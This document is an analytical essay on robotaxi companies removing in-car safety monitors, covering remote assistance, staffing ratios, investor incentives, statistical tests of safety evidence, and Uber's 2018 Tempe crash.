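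The companies were more open about delays, giving averages of about 100 to 300 milliseconds for a signal to travel one way between car and assistant. Waymo's medians were 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. In 250 milliseconds a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres, and the assistant then needs time to understand the scene and answer. Remote assistants therefore can't replace a safety driver who brakes at the last moment, and Waymo wrote that the requests for assistance aren't designed for real-time collision avoidance. When a company replaces safety drivers with remote assistants of this kind, people elsewhere take over advising the car, and its software takes over the emergency response.

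Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control than the other companies described. They can take over a car that is stationary or moving at up to 2 miles an hour, then drive it at up to 10. Tesla called this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. It named its two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but did not say how many people work there. A full count of remote staff would not have included the people in the cars that followed Tesla's robotaxis in January 2026.

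### Advice or driving?

Waymo insists that its agents advise its cars but do not drive them. Its software stays in control and can reject a suggestion. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects that a person can do part of the driving without steering. The piece responds to a Senate hearing on 4 February and predates Waymo's letter. Koopman's example is an agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is. Waymo had described such advice as just one more input to the software, but an accelerator pedal in a modern car is also an input to software, and the person pressing it is clearly driving.

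A recent incident gives this objection some support. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software could have rejected the advice but did not. One case can't show how often this happens, and it is unclear whether the assistant was abroad or whether delay played any part.

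Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, argues that people should treat the partnership between humans and self-driving software as normal, which is compatible with counting the humans. Whether they are legally drivers matters for licences and liability, but a staffing count depends only on what they do. Anyone whose answer sometimes determines whether the car goes is doing safety work and belongs in the count.

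### Two ratios at Cruise

Two honest counts of the staff per vehicle at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, differ by a factor of more than 20. Cruise had about 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, when it stopped driverless operations in 2023. The New York Times reported that an operations staff of 1.5 workers per vehicle supported them, in a passage quoted by the blog DSHR (2023). Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

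Both figures can be right, because the larger one covers the whole operations staff. At 1.5 workers per vehicle, a fleet of 200 cars has 300 workers. One remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars means only 10 to 13 on duty at a time, or about 42 to 56 employees if the service ran day and night. If the 300 includes everyone employed, not just those on shift, remote assistants made up less than a fifth of them. Critics were wrong to quote 1.5 as the number of people secretly driving each car, and it was also wrong to treat one in 20 as all the human work behind the fleet.

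The dispute over how often people helped has a similar explanation. The New York Times' sources said workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise said there was one remote session every four to five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, Gizmodo reported. Vogt added that the newspaper's figure was based on sessions the cars had started, many of which the cars resolved before a human looked, according to Teslarati.

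Cruise's own numbers imply that sessions were short. At an assumed 15 miles an hour, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2–4% of that is 19 to 48 seconds. That would be long enough for someone to look at a picture and confirm a plan, but is hard to reconcile with continuous remote driving.

Human Progress published an argument that covering 3,000 vehicles with only 70 agents proves Waymo's software handles the vast majority of driving alone. The arithmetic supports this, because even if the agents were never idle and helped one car at a time, they could assist for only about 4.4% of driving time. But Cruise's 2–4% is also below that limit, so staffing alone can't show that Waymo's cars in 2026 need less help than Cruise's did in 2023. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially, which would be much better evidence if it published the rate.

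### Ratios offered to investors

Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though Human Progress notes that they have since relaxed this rule. Pony.ai has told investors that one remote assistant can monitor up to 20 vehicles. That figure is a maximum, and the average may be lower. On its March 2026 call, the company said its safety record had made remote assistants more efficient, but it gave no new ratio.

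Distance driven between human interventions is a common measure of self-driving software, but Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang Haojun, considers it irrelevant once there is no driver in the car, LongPort reported. Wang would look instead at fleet size and the remote assistance ratio.

The ratio of cars to assistants then becomes a signal itself, and a company can raise it without improving its cars, by giving each assistant 30 cars instead of 20 and letting the cars wait longer for an answer. Investors who see the ratio rise should check requests per mile and waiting times. The technology has probably improved if requests fell by a third while waiting times stayed the same, but if waiting times doubled with no change in requests, the company has only assigned more cars to each assistant.

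### What the empty seat costs

Suppose each person who watches or assists a car costs $30 an hour, including overheads. The cost of each hour a robotaxi spends on the road then depends on where these people are and how many cars each of them covers.

| Arrangement | Cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|
| Monitor in the car | $30 |
| Monitor in a following car | At least $30, plus the second car |
| One remote worker for 3 cars | $10 |
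| One remote worker for 20 cars | $1.50 |
| One remote worker for 40 cars | $0.75 |

A following car needs a driver, and if a second person keeps watch, the staff cost is $60. So a company can remove the staff member passengers see while its total costs go up.

Suppose a company has 100 robotaxis with a monitor in each, and supervision costs $3,000 an hour. It moves 20 of the monitors into following cars, which cost another $10 an hour each to run. A fifth of the robotaxis now have nobody watching from inside, but supervision costs have risen to $3,200 an hour. If remote workers on the same pay, each overseeing 40 cars, had replaced those 20 monitors, the cost would have fallen to $2,415. A passenger in one of the 20 robotaxis might see no difference between the two arrangements.

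Even a genuine removal saves less than it appears to in the table, because remote assistants are only part of the staff. At Cruise, 1.5 employees per car working 40-hour weeks would cost $1,800 per car each week at the same rate. With 100 hours of driving a week, that is $18 per vehicle-hour, compared with $1.50 to $2 for its remote assistants alone.

Replacing a $30 monitor with $0.75 of remote assistance would save 97.5%. For comparison, replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis reduced frontline jobs by 57% to 76% in a 2024 model reported by Salvador. The George Washington University researchers based the model partly on interviews with 27 experts. The remaining jobs also tended to pay more, so the wage bill would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of jobs.

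## How to tell whether investors were the audience and what they paid

Savings on this scale could explain many cuts even if investors had no influence. Showing that investors mattered requires evidence that managers expected them to reward this particular step. The strongest evidence would be a contract under which investors pay once the staff are gone. The next strongest is a pay plan that rewards managers for removing the staff, followed by what managers tell investors on earnings calls, and then by timing, such as cuts made just before a funding round or a stock market listing. A jump in the share price usually gets the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence.

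The evidence is in this order because managers can only act on a reward they know about. A contract or pay plan exists before the decision and states what it pays for, whereas the share price moves afterwards. Timing is in between because managers usually know when they will next need money, but a removal close to that date may have many other explanations.

### The $1.35 billion that SoftBank owed Cruise

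Cruise had a contract of this kind with the Vision Fund of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. In May 2018 the fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. It would pay $900 million at once and $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial deployment (Korosec, 2018, *SoftBank Will Invest $2.25 Billion in GM’s Self-Driving Car Unit Cruise*).

Under the contract, GM Cruise Holdings' *Form of Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2018), the second payment depended on Cruise being ready to "commercially deploy vehicles in fully driverless operation". Cruise had to notify SoftBank within three business days of reaching that point, and SoftBank then had 50 days to pay. If SoftBank also missed a 15-day grace period, the annual return on its preferred shares would fall from 7% to 3.5%, and those shares would convert into fewer common shares.

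Under the contract, SoftBank also paid $1,000 per share in the first round and would pay $1,515.15 in the second. So the two sides had agreed in 2018 that a share should cost about 50% more once Cruise reached the driverless milestone, though some of the increase would have reflected the time between the rounds.

The payment clause ties the money to readiness and does not mention safety drivers. But it sets no crash rate or other safety figure for Cruise to meet, and the notice came from Cruise. By 2022 the company was describing the condition more simply. Cruise began giving the public free rides without a safety driver in late January, and on 1 February its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, announced that SoftBank had agreed to invest the money "when we started operating fully driverless cars" (Demaitre, 2022, *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*). General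 Motors (GM) said on its earnings call that the rides had triggered SoftBank's obligation (Taipei Times, 2022). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that this "major milestone" brought Cruise closer to paid rides and to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2022).

SoftBank never paid the $1.35 billion. On 17 March GM agreed to buy SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and to invest the $1.35 billion "in place of SoftBank", according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2022). If Cruise gave notice on 1 February, SoftBank's 50 days would have ended on 23 March, six days after the agreement.

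SoftBank declined to explain its exit. *GM bets $3.5 billion more on self-driving tech unit as SoftBank exits* (Shepardson and Jin, 2022) noted that SoftBank was struggling with debts and that its chief executive had promised to sell "a good chunk of assets". The article also reported doubts about Cruise's revenue, since the company was still waiting for a permit to charge for driverless rides. SoftBank may have needed the cash, lost confidence in Cruise, or both. Either way, it made a good profit on the roughly $1.2 billion it had invested, according to the article's source.

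The contract is strong evidence that driverless operation would bring Cruise money, but weaker evidence that Cruise hurried to get it. Demaitre noted that Cruise had planned to launch at scale in 2019 but delayed because of safety and regulatory concerns. Cruise therefore left the $1.35 billion unclaimed for more than two years after the planned launch. The money was also an investment, for which SoftBank would have received shares. Cruise was not desperate for cash either, since it had attracted $2.75 billion of investment in 2021.

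A stock market listing does not explain the timing either. *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that GM dismissed Cruise's previous chief executive, Dan Ammann, in December 2021 after he pushed for a listing, and that the buyout ended the debate. To show that the contract brought the removal forward, an outsider would need evidence such as an internal schedule that Cruise changed to claim the payment. S&P Global reported that GM eventually decided to stop funding its robotaxi business after investing $10 billion.

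### What Tesla pays Elon Musk for

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that includes a goal for Tesla to have a daily average of at least one million robotaxis in commercial operation over three consecutive months. The award agreement, in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), defines a robotaxi as a vehicle that uses Tesla's self-driving software to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle".

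This definition appears to require that the driver's seat be empty, or at least that nobody drive from it. It is less clear whether a monitor can sit in the passenger seat, because Tesla could argue that someone who only watches is not a driver. The definition doesn't exclude remote assistance or cars that follow the vehicle. Tesla's board, or a committee of it, has the final say on what the terms mean, provided it acts in good faith.

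The award consists of 12 equal blocks of shares. To earn the first, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operational goals, such as a million robots or a million robotaxis. Each further block requires a higher market value and one more goal. At a market value of $2 trillion, the first block would be worth about $10 billion after deducting the $334.09 a share Musk must pay, based on the share count in Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025). Musk could not collect any shares until seven and a half years after the grant.

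If events outside Tesla's control, such as regulation, substantially hinder the robotaxi goal, Musk can still earn shares on market value alone from September 2028.

The plan rewards Musk for removing drivers from a million cars, and doing so in a few cars in Austin brings that goal hardly any closer. The market value targets could give him a more immediate reason to impress investors, but a brief jump in the share price would do little to meet them, because Tesla's average value has to reach each target over both six months and thirty days. A 4% rise that lasted one day would increase the thirty-day average by about 0.2%. Musk would gain much more from a lasting belief among investors that Tesla had mastered driverless cars.

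More than 75% of the votes cast were for the award, although ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise shareholders on voting, opposed it. The vote shows that investors wanted driverless cars, and Musk knew this before he announced that the monitors were gone.

### Tesla's monitors, from promise to removal

Tesla launched its Austin service in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in the front of each car. On the October earnings call, Musk told investors to expect no safety drivers in large parts of the city by year's end. Bonk describes the promise as covering the whole fleet. In December, Musk said that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

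On 22 January 2026, Musk announced the first drives without monitors. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote the same day that only "a few" of the vehicles would run without them. A video described by Electrek showed two of these vehicles, each with a black Tesla close behind.

A following car can be a normal stage of testing. A company that has only ever run its cars with somebody inside doesn't know what will happen when the front seat is empty and, for instance, a passenger leaves a door open. Keeping staff nearby for the first few weeks is more careful than sending the cars out alone. Electrek accepted that the arrangement was temporary and for testing, but objected to the way Musk presented it. That objection is fair. The announcement was misleading because investors learned from it that the monitors had left the cars, but not that other staff were following.

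The timing of the announcement is only mildly suspicious. It came three weeks after the promised deadline and six days before Tesla reported its annual results. But companies report four times a year, so about one day in 13 falls within the week before a report. Musk also spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos that day, which could have seemed suspicious too. A match with one such date is weaker evidence when there are many to choose from.

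The October promise is better evidence because Musk gave investors a date before the monitors left, so keeping the monitors longer would disappoint those investors. Yet Tesla missed that date by three weeks for a few cars and by more than seven months for the whole Austin fleet. If only pleasing investors had mattered, Tesla could have removed the monitors from every car by New Year.

By summer some investors were impatient with the slow rollout. The financial columnist Liam Denning, quoted in *More On Robotaxis* (2026), saw their discomfort in the questions that shareholders submitted for Tesla's quarterly results. Musk answered on the July results call that safety was the constraint. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Elluswamy, on the same call, cited more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents".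 Tesla did not define "notable". Managers on such calls have reason to sound both fast and careful, so their statements are better evidence of whom they are addressing than of what they decided privately.

Tesla appears to have removed the monitors from its Austin robotaxis in August. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reported that Robotaxi Tracker, a volunteer project, logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor on board. The tracker's creator, Ethan McKanna, had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. He had also recently improved the tracker's sources, which accounted for part of the sudden increase it recorded. Riders' posts on social media support the finding. The data don't cover remote staff, and Bonk notes that remote human drivers were connected to some of the rides that had looked unsupervised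 earlier in the year.

Tesla's own figures suggest that the August service was more than a display. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company said on 3 September that its cars had passed one million unsupervised miles. The cars drove at least 620,000 of those miles in the six weeks after the earnings call, or about 14,400 a day. The Next Web reported roughly 30 driverless cars running in Dallas and Houston, which with Austin's 54 makes about 84. Each would have driven about 170 miles a day, which is believable for a taxi.

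The increase in September looks more like a show. Tesla launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in Austin on 3 September and invited supporters to ride in it. For most of the year, the tracker had recorded between 20 and 40 Tesla robotaxis carrying passengers there. That number rose above 100, then fell to eight by 22 September, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*. Tesla had 476 vehicles registered in Texas at the time. However, the tracker depends largely on passengers who log their own rides, and many enthusiasts had just gone home, so some of the fall may reflect fewer observers rather than fewer cars.

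### Measuring what investors paid

An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a share price beyond what the market's own movement would explain. It uses two simple equations:

expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

A return here is the percentage change in price over a day. β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Analysts estimate both from several months of prices that end before the event, so the news cannot affect the estimates.

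On 22 January 2026 Tesla's actual return was about 4%. If the market rose by 0.5%, Tesla's β is 2 and its α is zero, then its expected return was 1% and its abnormal return was about 3%. At a market value of $1 trillion, roughly Meridian's figure for the time of the award, that abnormal return is worth about $30 billion.

If the announcement caused even a hundredth of the abnormal return, it added $300 million to Tesla's market value. Lower wages alone would not explain that. At the $30 an hour used earlier, monitors in ten cars around the clock would cost $2.6 million a year, and the cars sent to follow the ten probably cost Tesla more than the monitors had. Investors would have been responding to what they inferred from the empty seats about the technology, or about other investors' demand for Tesla's shares.

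But one day's price can't show that the announcement caused the rise. Tesla's shares often move sharply for no obvious reason. If their abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%, a move this large, up or down, happens on about one day in three.

A shorter window would give better, though still not strong, evidence. Electrek reported that most of the rise came after Musk's post. Suppose two percentage points of it came within an hour. With the same volatility, the standard deviation over one hour of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day is about 1.2%, so a move of two points would happen by chance in roughly one hour in 11.

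Even a perfectly timed jump in the shares might have had another cause, because Musk again claimed in Davos that day that Tesla had "solved autonomy". Investors could have been reacting to that claim, the removal, or both, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the two because they concerned the same technology. It would help to know exactly when Musk spoke and whether the shares had already begun to move.

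The price change at the announcement also reflects only what investors did not already expect. They knew about the October promise and the December tests. If they thought a removal was 70% likely, and it would add 10% to Tesla's value, the announcement would raise the price by only 3%. The price can therefore rise only slightly even when investors value the removal highly, and a company might get most of the gain when it makes the promise. The removal then keeps the price from falling back.

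Later prices can show whether investors felt misled. Pictures of the chase cars appeared on the day of the announcement. If the abnormal return disappeared once the pictures had spread, investors had probably taken "no safety monitor in the car" to mean no supervision at all. If it lasted, they either saw the chase cars as a stage of testing or didn't care about them.

Researchers could get a firmer answer by averaging the abnormal returns from many removals at different companies. With the same daily volatility, the average of 25 unrelated events has a standard error of 0.6%, so chance would be very unlikely to produce an average abnormal return of 3%. But finding 25 suitable events is difficult, because many robotaxi companies are small parts of large ones. If a removal added $500 million to a subsidiary's value, it would raise a $50 billion parent's share price by 1%, but a $2 trillion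 parent's by only 0.025%, which is far too little to detect.

### Why a price rise says little about motive

Even if an event study showed that investors added billions to a company's market value because it removed its monitors, it would not show that managers removed them for that reason. The share price could rise just as much if the company only wanted to save wages, and it could fall even if the company was trying to impress investors.

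A rise in the share price adds little evidence that managers cut staff to impress investors. Suppose the price rises after 60% of the cuts managers make for that purpose and after 50% of the cuts they make for other reasons. Someone who thought the two kinds of cut equally likely should, after seeing the price rise, raise the probability that the cut was meant to impress investors from 50% to only about 55%.

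The price reaction is more useful for judging the company's next cut. After 22 January, managers at Tesla and its competitors had seen Tesla's shares rise on news that a few cars were running without safety staff on board. Any of them planning a later removal could be more confident that investors would reward it.

### How investors react to ordinary layoffs

Investors don't welcome every job cut, which makes their reaction to Tesla's news more remarkable. Hallock (1998), in *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance*, found that share prices at large US companies fell slightly, on average, when the companies announced layoffs. Farber and Hallock (2009), in *The changing relationship between job loss announcements and stock prices*, found that the reaction became less negative between 1970 and 1999. One possible reason is that more companies were cutting jobs to become more efficient,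 and fewer because customers had stopped buying.

When a company announces layoffs, investors learn that it will spend less on wages, which is good for profits, but also that it may have less work for people to do. Investors' average reaction depends on which is the bigger surprise. When a robotaxi company removes its safety monitors, few investors would suspect that demand for rides has fallen, so the bad news is mostly absent.

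A company that attributes layoffs to AI can benefit from the same difference. Investors who might have inferred weak demand are told instead that software is doing the work. To estimate what that explanation is worth, a researcher could compare the abnormal returns of companies that gave it with those of similar companies that made equally large cuts but gave another reason. But companies whose AI works are probably more likely to mention it, so part of the difference in returns would reflect their technology rather than the explanation.

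Hallock's study also shows the risk of inferring motives from pay. Chief executives whose companies had announced layoffs earned more than others, as they would if they were being rewarded for cutting jobs, but the difference disappeared once Hallock accounted for other characteristics, such as company size.

### Rival explanations

The investor explanation has to compete with several others, and each predicts something that an outsider might be able to observe.

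| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Investors | The company moves the date to fit a payment, a funding round or a promise to shareholders, and publicises the removal to them |
| General layoffs | Safety staff lose posts at about the same rate as comparable departments |
| Real automation | The staff had less and less to correct before they left, under the same conditions and workload |
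| Reorganisation | The same functions continue elsewhere, with as many people and as much authority |
| Politics | Cuts follow a change of government or a political threat, and fall on the work that politicians attacked |
| Resignations | People leave before any decision to cut, and the company tries to replace them |

Some of these explanations can be true together, so real automation is evidence against an investor motive only if the timing also fits. If the corrections stopped in March and the staff left in April, the automation's readiness explains the date of the cuts well. A funding round that closed in May is a better explanation if corrections were still frequent when the staff left.

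Political motives can be particularly hard to separate from a wish to please investors, because shareholders may welcome a cut that keeps a government friendly. The best comparison is with companies that face the same political pressure but do not need to raise money or support a share price. If those companies make similar cuts at the same time, pleasing investors was probably not the main reason.

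### Comparing cut rates

Suppose a company of 2,000 people cuts 200 posts, including 15 of the 50 in its safety team.

| Group | Staff before | Posts cut | Cut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Other support teams, such as personnel and legal | 400 | 112 | 28% |
| Engineering and sales | 1,550 | 73 | 4.7% |
| Whole company | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

The safety team lost posts at three times the company's overall rate. If the company had chosen the 200 posts it cut at random, the team would have lost about five, and the chance of it losing 15 or more would have been below one in ten thousand.

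The company may still not have singled out safety. At the 28% rate of the other support teams, the safety team would have lost 14 posts instead of 15. The company seems to have protected the people who build and sell its product and cut everyone else. That may be a poor decision about safety, but it gives no reason to think managers wanted to show investors that the technology no longer needed watching. If the other support teams had lost only 5% of their posts, the safety team's 30% would need a separate explanation.

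Percentages mean less for small teams. If a team of five loses two people, its cut rate is 40%, but with a company-wide rate of 10%, a loss at least that large would happen by chance about one time in 12. Many specialised safety teams are this small, so the company's stated reason for cutting each post will be more informative than the rate.

Even if a company cut its safety team at about the same rate as other departments, managers may have ordered the whole round of layoffs to please investors. Comparing the rates can only show whether the company treated the safety team differently.

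Resignations also need to be counted separately from layoffs. Suppose six of the 15 safety staff who left had resigned before anyone planned the layoffs. The company then cut nine of the remaining 44 posts, or about 20%, a lower rate than in the other support teams if none of their losses were resignations. But if the company replaced most of the people who resigned from other departments and none of those who resigned from safety, it still chose to shrink the safety team by those six posts.

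## How to check that the evidence of safety came before the removal

A company that wants to impress investors may still have cars that are ready to run without monitors. To find out, an outsider has to look at what the company knew before it removed the monitors. Readiness evidence is data or argument showing that a system is safe enough without the people being removed. Evidence gathered after the removal can show that the company was right, but it can't have been the reason for the decision.

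### What the company should already have

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robotaxi, the company would specify the streets, speeds and weather, then argue that the car detects hazards in those conditions and stops safely when something breaks. The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and chooses the tests. Uber's designers had not considered people crossing outside a crosswalk, so no number of tests with pedestrians on crosswalks would have revealed the flaw that contributed to the Tempe crash.

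The company should also compare its crash rate fairly with that of human drivers. Waymo (2023) suggested counting only the kinds of collision that human drivers would normally report, and adjusting for road type, traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's sensors record scrapes that a person wouldn't report, so counting every collision makes it look worse than it is. If the company doesn't adjust for driving conditions, easy roads can make the robotaxi look better than it is.

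Crash rates from miles driven with a monitor on board need another correction, because the monitor prevents some crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 supervised miles without a crash, but its monitors take over 40 times. The company simulates what would have happened without each takeover and finds that two would have ended in a crash. The estimated crash rate without monitors is then 20 per million miles, rather than zero.

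Finally, the company should decide in advance what result would justify removing the monitors. Otherwise it can wait for a lucky run. A car that needs a critical correction every 10,000 miles on average has a 14% chance of going 20,000 miles without one. If the company can try six such stretches, the chance that at least one is free of critical corrections is 58%. A rule written and dated beforehand, such as "no critical corrections in the next 20,000 miles on these streets", gives the company one attempt and lets an outsider check whether the company followed it.

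### The rule of three

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for judging how many miles are enough. If a car has driven n miles without a certain kind of crash, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of such crashes is about 3/n per mile.

The rule follows from the probability of having no crashes. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This equals 5% when rn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash.

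| Kind of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Upper bound after 1 million miles with none | Upper bound after 100 million miles with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 (assumed) | 3 | 0.03 |
| Injury | 2.8 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Fatal | about 0.012 | 3 | 0.03 |

The injury rate is the human benchmark in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, a study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that Waymo published. The fatal rate is a rough national average. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) put US road deaths at more than 38,000 a year, and Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year. The rate for minor crashes is an assumption, because people don't report so many of them.

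A million miles without a crash would show that a car has fewer minor crashes than human drivers do. It would not quite show the same for injuries, and it would show almost nothing about deaths, because the upper bound on the car's death rate would be 250 times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the bound would still be two and a half times the human rate. A company would need about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars kill no more often than human drivers do. That would take 14 months at the four million miles a week that Waymo now drives, and more than 47 years at the 14,400 miles a day that Tesla's unsupervised cars averaged last summer.

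Before it removes the monitors, a company can't use driverless miles to prove that its cars rarely kill people, so it has to argue from simulations, tests and less serious crashes. It then has to start by removing monitors from only a few cars, which limits the harm if the argument is wrong. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would injure someone about every 36,000 miles, and would have only a 6% chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without injuring anyone.

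The rule holds only if the car and the conditions stay the same, so a major software update or a move to a snowy city weakens the earlier evidence. It also applies only to a record with no crashes. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n after one crash, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

### How Uber went from two operators to one

Uber had little of this evidence when it cut staff from its cars in Tempe. At first each car carried two people. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* describes a pilot, who watched the driving and stood ready to take over, and a co-pilot, who called out road signs, noted abnormal behaviour and talked to the base. According to Wired, the person in the driver's seat would name a cyclist or a stop sign, and the other would confirm on a laptop that the system had detected it.

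Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. Its stated reasons were simpler note-taking and more test cars on the road. Both may be true, but neither is evidence that the car needed less watching.

The available evidence suggested that Uber's cars were not ready to run with fewer safety drivers. Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, cites a New York Times report that the cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. In California that year, Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention and General Motors more than 1,200. Companies count interventions differently and drive on different roads, but that can hardly explain why GM's figure was more than 90 times Uber's target. Even with that figure, GM's Cruise still used two safety drivers, as Beene and Levin (2019) noted in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*.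 By late 2017 Uber was driving 84,000 miles a week, which at 13 miles per intervention would mean more than 6,000 interventions a week.

Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's operators, told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only more mature versions of the software. Uber then relied on that driver even more. In November, according to Business Insider, engineers turned off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They reasoned that sudden moves could endanger other drivers, and that the operator would already have taken over if the threat was real. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

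Nobody outside Uber was checking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that Arizona's committee to oversee self-driving vehicles had met only twice and that the state had collected no safety information from the companies.

Some employees objected. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, emailed executives to ask for a second operator in every car and a much smaller fleet. Miller wrote that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that several backup drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

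### Whom the change was meant to please

The operator in the Tempe crash told the NTSB that the move to one operator per car "seemed to be more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology" and that it coincided with a change of chief executive, according to *Serious safety lapses led to Uber's fatal self-driving crash, new documents suggest* (Hawkins, 2019). Uber replied that it had made the decision before the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, arrived. An operator would not normally know why managers made a decision, so her statement is better treated as evidence that she had seen no improvement that would explain the change.

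Employees also described pressure to impress Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing the self-driving unit and planned to take a test ride around April 2018. They told Business Insider that the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, liked to say that it needed to "sizzle". Citing half a dozen employees and internal documents, Business Insider reported that Meyhofer wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures, such as miles driven. Some staff could earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

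A chief executive deciding whether to keep spending at least $600 million a year on a unit is in much the same position as an investor, and the unit's managers had a similar reason to show progress. But they probably signalled it through mileage rather than by removing the second operator. Wired called miles driven in autonomous mode a key sign of a programme's vitality at the time, and employees recalled leaders telling operators to "crush miles". Uber's total rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash. Having one operator per car let Uber cover more miles with the same staff.

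This account has gaps. If Uber is right about when it made the decision, the wish to impress Khosrowshahi can't have prompted it, though it could have discouraged managers from reversing it. Uber also denied that cost was a factor. Its stated need for more cars on the road is a little hard to reconcile with its staffing by the following March. If the 254 operators in Tempe had worked in pairs for 40 hours a week, they could have kept all 40 cars out for about 18 hours a day, before subtracting time for breaks and briefings.

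### What the NTSB blamed on the change

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue. The operator was alone and had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator had spent 34% of that time looking down towards her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of road where the crash happened.

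NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

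The switch to one operator appears only in the separate findings, not in that statement. The NTSB found that the switch placed extra demands on the operator, removed a safeguard, and made the weak oversight more harmful. It did not find that a second operator would have prevented Herzberg's death.

The move from two operators to one could have contributed to the crash in two ways. The extra work on the tablet probably played no part, because the operator had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes before the crash, although she told investigators that she had been using it. The loss of a companion is a more likely contributor. Uber relied on operators to report colleagues who used their phones, and its managers usually checked the video only after such a report. With one person in each car, the colleague best placed to notice was gone. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs told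 Wired that they would not have done so with somebody beside them. Their claim is believable, although they had an interest in making it.

Uber told Business Insider that the second person's role had been to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. That may have been the formal role, but a person in the passenger seat could still warn the driver. When Uber restored the position in December 2018, it had the passenger also monitor the road. It also limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

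Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo builds into the car, because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the system on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour before hitting her in the other three. Removing a monitor is more dangerous when the company has already removed the monitor's backup.

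Uber had driven too few miles on this route to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers, though the record could easily have reassured it. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the death rate after that many miles without a death is 5.4 per million miles, about 450 times the human rate.

### Whether an inattentive monitor is worth keeping

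The Tempe crash also provides an argument for removing monitors. People are very bad at watching automation for failures, and the NTSB cited research showing that they get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had driven the loop more than 70 times, and the car asked her to take over only once in her last 39 minutes of driving. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB described this loss of vigilance so well and then named the operator as the probable cause.

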